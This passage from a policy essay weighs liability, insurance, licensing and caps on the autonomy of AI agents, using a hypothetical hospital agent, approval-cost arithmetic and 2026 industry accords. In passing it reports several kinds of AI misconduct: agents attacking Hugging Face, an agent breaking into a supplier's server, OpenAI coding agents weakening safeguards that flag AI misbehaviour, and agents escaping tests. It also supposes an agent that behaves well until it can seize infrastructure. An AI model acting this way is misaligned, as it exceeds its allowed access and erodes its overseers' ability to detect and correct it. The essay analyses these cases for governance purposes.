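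The liability clauses drafted for the hospital already offer another remedy by letting victims recover the whole loss from the company that holds the agent's licence. If that company is a large developer, it could pay when a small hospital couldn't. However, the developer might put the licence in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts only occasionally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

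A tax could also work. A firm with $10 million can't pay for a $50 million accident, but it can pay $50,000 for each year it runs an agent unattended. The regulator would have to know the expected harm to set the tax, and victims would need a compensation fund.

Compulsory insurance or a tax would still let a firm run an agent unattended if it is willing to pay for the risk. A firm's inability to pay for an accident is therefore a weak argument for capping its agent's autonomy, unless nobody can observe how the firm supervises the agent or estimate the risk.

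### Punitive damages for near misses

In the Noema article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company held liable and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead.

US transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, damages for a million deaths would exceed $13 trillion, more than any company is worth. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to award or receive damages.

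In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the company pay before a disaster happens. When an agent does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that worse outcome.

Suppose a flaw in a developer's agents has a 1% chance each year of causing a break-in that costs $1 million, and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. If the developer can pay at most $10 billion, liability leaves out $90 billion of the disaster, or an expected

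0.00001 × $90 billion = $900,000 a year.

To make up for this, the court would have to add $900,000 ÷ 0.01, or $90 million, to the damages for the $1 million break-in. The developer would then have the right incentive to fix the flaw, even if the disaster never happened.

The method would require a court to know the one in 100,000 figure, and if the true chance were one in 10,000, the extra damages should be $900 million. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages, and here they would be 90 times as high. The method would also give developers a strong reason to hide small incidents.

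Weil acknowledges two deeper problems. The method can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. An agent that behaved perfectly until it could take over critical infrastructure would produce no near misses. Weil also agrees, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the disaster. For example, a developer might train its agents to avoid small, noticeable break-ins without making a large one less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages largely on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. That is the right thing to measure, but it may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

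### What payment leaves out

Money can't bring back a dead patient or make leaked medical records private again. In economic theory, damages can still prevent future accidents if they are high enough, but in practice they may be too low. American damages for a death depend heavily on lost earnings, so a hospital may owe relatively little for killing a retired patient of 85. Even if the law raised the amount, the family might still want to know why the patient died.

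Strict liability could make the hospital less likely to explain what went wrong. In a negligence case, the hospital has to defend its conduct, so the family's lawyer can ask why the agent had such wide access and whether anyone read its log. In a strict liability case, the family has to prove only that the agent caused the death and how much they lost. If the hospital admits both, it can pay without explaining anything. The family gets compensation more easily, but the accountability gap may grow.

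People can also treat a payment for harm as the price of permission to cause it. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had several Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. A hospital that pays an insurance premium every year might similarly see its patients' injuries as something it has paid for.

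*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that strict liability is more than a price, because the damages make up for a wrong. It says people owe one another a kind of care that depends on human perception and judgment. For example, a driver who sees a child near the kerb guesses what the child might do and slows down. Someone who hands such a task over to a thing that can't care about others wrongs the people it injures, even if the decision to do so was reasonable and the risk was low.

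The article applies this distinction to AI. If a system assists a driver who keeps control, the court should ask whether the driver was negligent. If the system replaces the driver, whoever delegated the driving should be strictly liable for any injuries. The hospital's agent replaced a technician, so the patients could say that the hospital wronged them by leaving the work to software.

Unlike the economic account, this theory gives patients a reason to regard the payment as an acknowledgement that someone treated them badly. But it seems to apply too widely. Traffic lights replaced police officers who could see a child near the kerb, and hardly anyone thinks that this wronged pedestrians. The theory also implies that replacing a careless human with a much safer machine wrongs the few people the machine injures. Language-model agents fit the theory less well than dynamite does, since some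 of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and refused to join in, though they may not have cared about anyone.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't support a legal cap on the autonomy of AI agents. The article's remedy for wrongful delegation is compensation, and the licence clauses drafted earlier already require the licensed company to explain any harm.

### Harm by the state

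Liability puts less pressure on governments than on companies. When a city pays damages for a wrongful arrest based on a software error, taxpayers fund them, and the officials who chose the software may lose nothing. Governments can also limit the claims they accept. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), people in North Carolina sought compensation for damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft. The US Supreme Court held that the statute allowing people to sue the federal government for injuries doesn't cover strict liability. Unless Congress changes that, anyone harmed by a federal agency's AI agent will usually have to prove that someone was at fault.

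Compensation doesn't always satisfy people who want someone to justify a decision, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. From 2015, the government used a crude automated calculation to decide that welfare recipients had received too much money, and unlawfully demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people. The average demand was only about A$4,000, so few people could afford to fight one alone. The government eventually settled a class action and refunded the money, but the public was still angry enough that a royal commission spent months questioning ministers and officials about who had known the scheme was unlawful. Robodebt was not a true responsibility gap, because many people were responsible and the software was far simpler than an AI agent.

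If a rule had required an official to decide each case, every recipient would have had someone to question before paying. The rule might also have stopped the scheme, because officials checking each debt could have noticed that the calculation was wrong. As with any approval rule, they would have needed enough time to check properly.

### Using both tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes the heaviest liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Everyone responsible for such a system would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

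A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing an approved auditor that its system is weak, narrow or passive. A passive system can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes. Systems that use little computing power or come with strong safety guarantees would also have safe harbours.

The hospital's agent would probably face the strictest rule, because it can do many kinds of expert work alone for two weeks. Adding an approval step wouldn't make it passive if someone could easily switch that step off. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, so Aguirre would add no strict liability for it. If a careful company's car killed a pedestrian, the responsibility gap would remain unless some other law closed it. The plan therefore depends more on how dangerous a system is than on how likely it is that nobody will be held responsible for what it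 does.

Aguirre doesn't expect liability to prevent large-scale disasters. The plan also includes licences that require more evidence of safety as systems become more powerful, hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and court orders to stop dangerous work. Aguirre supports liability partly because legislators could adopt it sooner than detailed regulation.

ARI's report, which leaves catastrophic harm aside, considers combining liability with a compensation fund. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for agents would pay the patients of a bankrupt hospital in full, but the hospital would still have lost only $10 million, so it would have no more reason to be careful. ARI also suggests that a developer that passes an audit could be immune from its customers'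 claims but still liable to bystanders. This seems sensible for the hospital, which chose to use the agent, and it would leave the patients' claims intact.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil gives liability a larger role. A Harvard College event notice (2026) describes Weil's framework as including insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

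A requirement to carry insurance could become a cap on autonomy. If the law requires $100 billion of cover and no insurer will sell it, the developer can't legally deploy the model. Insurers would then in effect decide how much autonomy is too much. They have their own money at stake, but they may refuse to cover a useful system only because nobody has data on it.

Four more clauses would add these ideas to the hospital's rule.

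19. Nobody may deploy an agent that can take consequential actions without insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, for the largest loss it could plausibly cause.
20. The deployer must let the insurer see the agent's logs and the results of the tests with planted requests.
21. If no insurer will cover that loss, the regulator must refuse a licence until the developer or deployer has limited the agent's access or independence enough to obtain cover.
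22. A public authority may not let an agent detain or penalize anyone, or withdraw a benefit. A named official must make the decision and give the reasons for it.

### What a cap adds

Clause 21 sets a cap based on the size of the harm. It would apply even to a developer that had accepted all the blame in advance, because no developer could pay for a million deaths.

The cap in Clause 22 is instead based on responsibility. Even if a benefits office's agent makes fewer mistakes than the office's human staff, and the office promptly repays anyone it wrongs, a claimant who loses her income can object that no official decided to take it away, and neither damages nor insurance resolves that objection.

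For the hospital's agent, a cap would add much less. If the group is insured and liable for all the harm, and the licensed company must explain what happened, patients have compensation and someone to question. An insurer would probably require approval before the agent used unfamiliar credentials, because the check costs little and the possible loss is large. A legal requirement would matter mainly where insurers can't tell whether firms carry out such checks, and its purpose would be patient safety.

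## What would limits on autonomy cost, and would they survive competition?

Every check in the hospital's rule takes somebody's time or makes the agent wait. Opponents of caps say these checks would cancel out much of what agents save, and that firms and countries without caps would take business from those that have them. Both objections depend on how much work and delay a cap adds, because rivals gain little from avoiding a small burden.

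### Two hours or a hundred

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing everything takes

2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a day,

which is full-time work for more than 12 people. If only 2% of the actions are consequential, there are 40 to review, and that takes two hours. At $75 an hour, reviewing everything costs $7,500 a day, while reviewing the consequential actions costs $150. A vaguer statute that made the deployer treat 10% of actions as consequential would cost $750.

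The burden grows quickly when one person runs several agents. At OpenAI, each researcher's agents run for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The table assumes that an agent takes 2,000 actions in each eight-hour day. The 0.8% row uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of its agents' actions that are irreversible.

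| Actions that need approval | Review time for one agent | Review time for 5.7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 hours | 570 hours |
| 2% | 2 hours | 11.4 hours |
| 0.8% | 48 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 6 minutes | 34 minutes |

At 2%, a researcher would spend more than her working day on approvals. The true share in a research laboratory may be much lower, since agents there mostly write and test code, and coding mistakes are usually reversible. But a legislature that tested its definition only on an office with one agent could badly underestimate how much time approvals would take elsewhere.

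An agent can lose more time waiting for approval than the approver spends reviewing. If an agent makes 40 requests a day, does nothing while it waits, and the approver takes 15 minutes to open each one, it loses ten hours a day. A request sent at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning. Agents can often do other work while they wait, and a large deployer can spread the cost of an overnight reviewer across hundreds of agents, which a clinic with one agent can't do.

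### What unattended agents contribute

The losses from a cap also depend on how much agents achieve without interruption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives detailed figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, double their rate in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their unaided success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the increase.

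These figures also suggest that people are still involved in most of the longer tasks. In an earlier report from 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A rule that makes an agent consult someone is less of a burden if the agent would have needed help anyway.

OpenAI's researchers value their agents. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. The question was hypothetical, though, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's agents are far better, but the trial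 is still a reason to measure how much agents help rather than rely on users' impressions.

Outside measurements point to a real but uncertain gain. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It estimated that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI points out, METR did not run a controlled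 experiment, and Anthropic removed much of what METR considered its best evidence from the published version, so readers can't check it. In July, METR (2026) had called claims that AI speeds up AI research credible but hard to quantify.

None of these studies measures what is gained by letting an agent work unattended. They compare working with AI to working without it, whereas under a limit on autonomy people would still have agents, but ones that stop more often. The figures also leave out the harm unattended agents do. According to an OpenAI incident report from October, cited by EconoTimes, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

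### What OpenAI's own restrictions cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed restrictions on itself that came close to a test of a cap. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and the computing power used for that training fell sharply.

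On 7 August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by another 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

So a restriction on one model left most of the chips in use. That supports the view that narrow caps sacrifice little, but doesn't prove it, since researchers had presumably been using the chips for Astra because they expected more from it. The same flexibility can weaken a cap. If a law restricted one kind of agent, some of the work would move to agents the law didn't cover, and some of the danger might move with it.

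### What a human driver would cost

A cap on autonomy can also lead to more deaths if the machine is safer than the people it would replace. The best evidence for this comes from driverless cars. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat to those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). A law requiring a human driver in each car would probably have led to more injuries.

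The comparison has limits. The researchers worked for Waymo, although they took the crash data from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The cars were new and well maintained, and they drove in only a few cities, mostly on ordinary streets rather than motorways. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober professional in a new car would do better than the benchmark. At the US rate of about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles of human driving would lead to about 0.7 deaths, which is too few to show whether the cars prevent deaths.

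Waymo's cars also achieved this record under a form of licensing. California requires permits for driverless cars, and it suspended those of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while Waymo expanded under the same permit system. The crash data are therefore a strong argument against requiring a driver in every car, but not against requiring a licence.

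Nobody has comparable data for agents that manage hospital servers, because nobody counts how many actions such agents take or how often people doing the same work cause harm. A legislature should want those numbers before it assumes that a cap would reduce or increase deaths.

### The country that goes first

A country that capped autonomy when others did not could lose business if buyers turned to cheaper foreign agents, if its own companies faced higher costs than their competitors abroad, or if its AI laboratories fell behind.

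The law can largely prevent the first loss by applying to every agent used in the country, wherever its developer is based. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. If every agent in German hospitals must ask before it uses an unfamiliar password, an American developer gets no advantage from being based abroad. German patients also can't easily go to a hospital in a country without the rule.

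This reply is weaker for exporters. A German drug company that has to supervise its agents competes with companies in countries where nobody has to. It is weakest for AI laboratories, whose agents help build the next model. Suppose a cap slowed a laboratory from METR's 1.9 times the historical rate back to the historical rate itself. After a year, it would have made as much progress as an uncapped rival makes in

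12 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months.

That is a worst case, because most caps would still let the laboratory use agents. But it explains why governments with leading laboratories worry about the objection.

American opponents of regulation mention China more often than any other rival. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. But China also has a rule much like Article 22 of the GDPR. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can refuse decisions that a company makes about them solely by automated means if those decisions have a major effect on their interests. They can also demand an explanation. A Western country that reserved similar decisions for humans would therefore give China little advantage, at least on paper. The Chinese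 law wouldn't stop an agent from shutting down a supplier's server, though, because that isn't a decision about a person.

The EU's experience partly supports the objection. The immediate reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties was that technical standards were late, but the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to cut administrative costs and make European firms more competitive. Fear of losing business can therefore weaken a rule before it takes effect. Because the duties had never applied, the delay does not show that they made any firm lose customers.

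### Overriding the states

In the United States, opponents of state AI regulation have made the same argument, but Congress has so far not blocked states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft federal legislation overriding those that conflicted with administration policy. The White House (2026) then proposed its National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

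Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that states have continued to legislate, mostly on chatbots and automated decisions. California's SB 947, on firing workers, became law during this campaign. An employer that kept its Californian warehouse would find it hard to escape that law by moving its headquarters, which may be one reason narrow rules on local decisions have survived. A state cap on how long a laboratory's agents may run would be much easier to avoid, since the laboratory could run them in another state.

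### A bill that would let agents do more

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would widen what agents may do for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would let people appoint an agent to shop, manage their accounts and handle their posts. Large online platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as users. Amazon, for example, could not simply exclude a rival company's shopping agent. The bill doesn't cover agents that control the user's browser, as Perplexity's does.

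In return, agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use the platforms, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, which summarizes the June draft. Agents would also have to follow the user's directions, keep real-time records and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. They could not pass their authority to another agent without the user's express consent, and the user could withdraw permission at any time.

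This licence would not limit autonomy. Nobody would have to approve each purchase, and the agent could work for as long as the user liked. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent goes beyond its instructions. It would require the FTC to develop proposals on harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but agents might be in wide use before those proposals became law.

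The law professor Ellen Goodman doubts that the technology for enforcing these duties exists yet (*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026). Developers can't produce a fully reliable record of why an agent acted as it did, and when several agents interact, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused the harm. Goodman thinks government could push companies to develop better auditing tools.

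The bill would override state laws only where they are inconsistent with it, but a state law that required a person to approve every purchase might well be inconsistent with a federal right to let an agent do the shopping. The bill is still in a Senate committee, so this conflict is hypothetical.

### When a rule helps sellers

Registration under Warner's bill could also make agents more valuable, since it would give them access to platforms that might otherwise shut them out. A rule can help careful sellers too, by making it easier for buyers to know whom to trust. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

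Suppose half the agents on sale are careful and worth $1,000 a day to a hospital, and half are careless and worth $400. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $700. If a careful agent costs $800 a day to provide, its developer will leave the market, and hospitals will be able to buy only careless ones. A licence that reliably identified careful agents might raise their cost by $100 a day, to $900, but their developer could then charge up to $1,000 and make a profit.

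Making an agent more trustworthy can increase sales only if it protects something buyers care about. A hospital will pay more for an agent that doesn't lose the hospital's records, but it may not pay more for one that leaves other companies' servers alone. Trust is therefore a good reason to doubt that every rule reduces sales, but it doesn't show that the market would reward every limit on autonomy.

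### Why developers ask for common limits

Several leading developers called for common rules in 2026. In July, Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a shared body to test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

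A company might want a rule that it won't adopt alone. Suppose two laboratories each earn $100 million a year. A limit on autonomy costs a laboratory $5 million, plus $20 million of business lost to the other if only one adopts it. Each laboratory without the limit has accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation, which costs each of the two $6 million.

| | Rival adopts the limit | Rival does not |
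|---|---|---|
| Laboratory adopts the limit | $95 million | $69 million |
| Laboratory does not | $114 million | $88 million |

Each laboratory earns more without the limit, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go without it and earn $88 million each, although each would earn $95 million if a law bound them both. Something like this may have happened to Anthropic's promise to pause development it couldn't make safe. According to the campaign website *Do not accept*, the company dropped the promise in 2026, saying that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead.

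If each laboratory's accidents cost each company only $2 million, both would earn $96 million without any limit and neither would ask for one. Companies have a commercial reason to want common limits when accidents hurt their own business, but much less reason when patients or suppliers bear the loss. Large developers may also favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. These developers mostly asked for testing, standards and a slower pace, none of which necessarily caps an agent's autonomy.

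### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House that Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have

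- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The part of the commitment closest to a limit on autonomy covers internal controls, which should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The agents did this to Hugging Face, and the hospital's agent did it to the supplier. But this part limits which systems an agent may enter, rather than how independently it may work. As reported, the commitment doesn't require anyone to approve an agent's actions, limit how long agents run or set levels of autonomy.

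The accord also does not bind the companies legally. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports no means of enforcing it. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already followed several of the practices, so we can learn little from their signatures about whether they would accept a limit that cost them money. The board committee might help with responsibility, because it would give a few identifiable people a duty to know about problems. If they ignored a report that agents were escaping from tests, they could not easily say afterwards that nobody could have known.

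Duball also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pushed for faster testing. If that is right, competition can weaken a company's safeguards even when its leaders say they want them, which is a reason to set limits by law rather than rely on companies' promises.

### Which cap would suffer most

Requiring human approval for consequential actions withstands the objection best, provided that the law defines those actions narrowly. A faster agent makes more approval requests a day, but it also completes more tasks, so the cost of approval per task needn't rise as agents improve. The main exceptions are laboratories where each person runs many agents, and small firms that can't keep an approver available at night.

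Licensing creates a greater competitive disadvantage because it delays releases. The length of task that agents can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If a regulator takes 90 days to review each new agent, a rival in a country without licences could by then be selling one that handles tasks about 1.8 times as long. Approving the developer's process for making updates would avoid most of that delay. A licence can also attract customers.

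The objection applies most strongly to a ban on long-horizon operation. Much of a long-running agent's value comes from working through nights and weekends, when nobody is there to check it, and the ban would sacrifice more of that value each time agents became able to work alone for longer. An exemption for isolated work would spare the archive's catalogue, and a daily review would be a fairly small burden for a hospital. AI laboratories would lose the most, because their agents speed up work on the next model. But the Hugging Face attack began in a laboratory, so a legislature worried about danger could hardly exempt them. One country could impose the limit on all of its own laboratories at once, but it would need an agreement with foreign governments to stop their laboratories from gaining an advantage.
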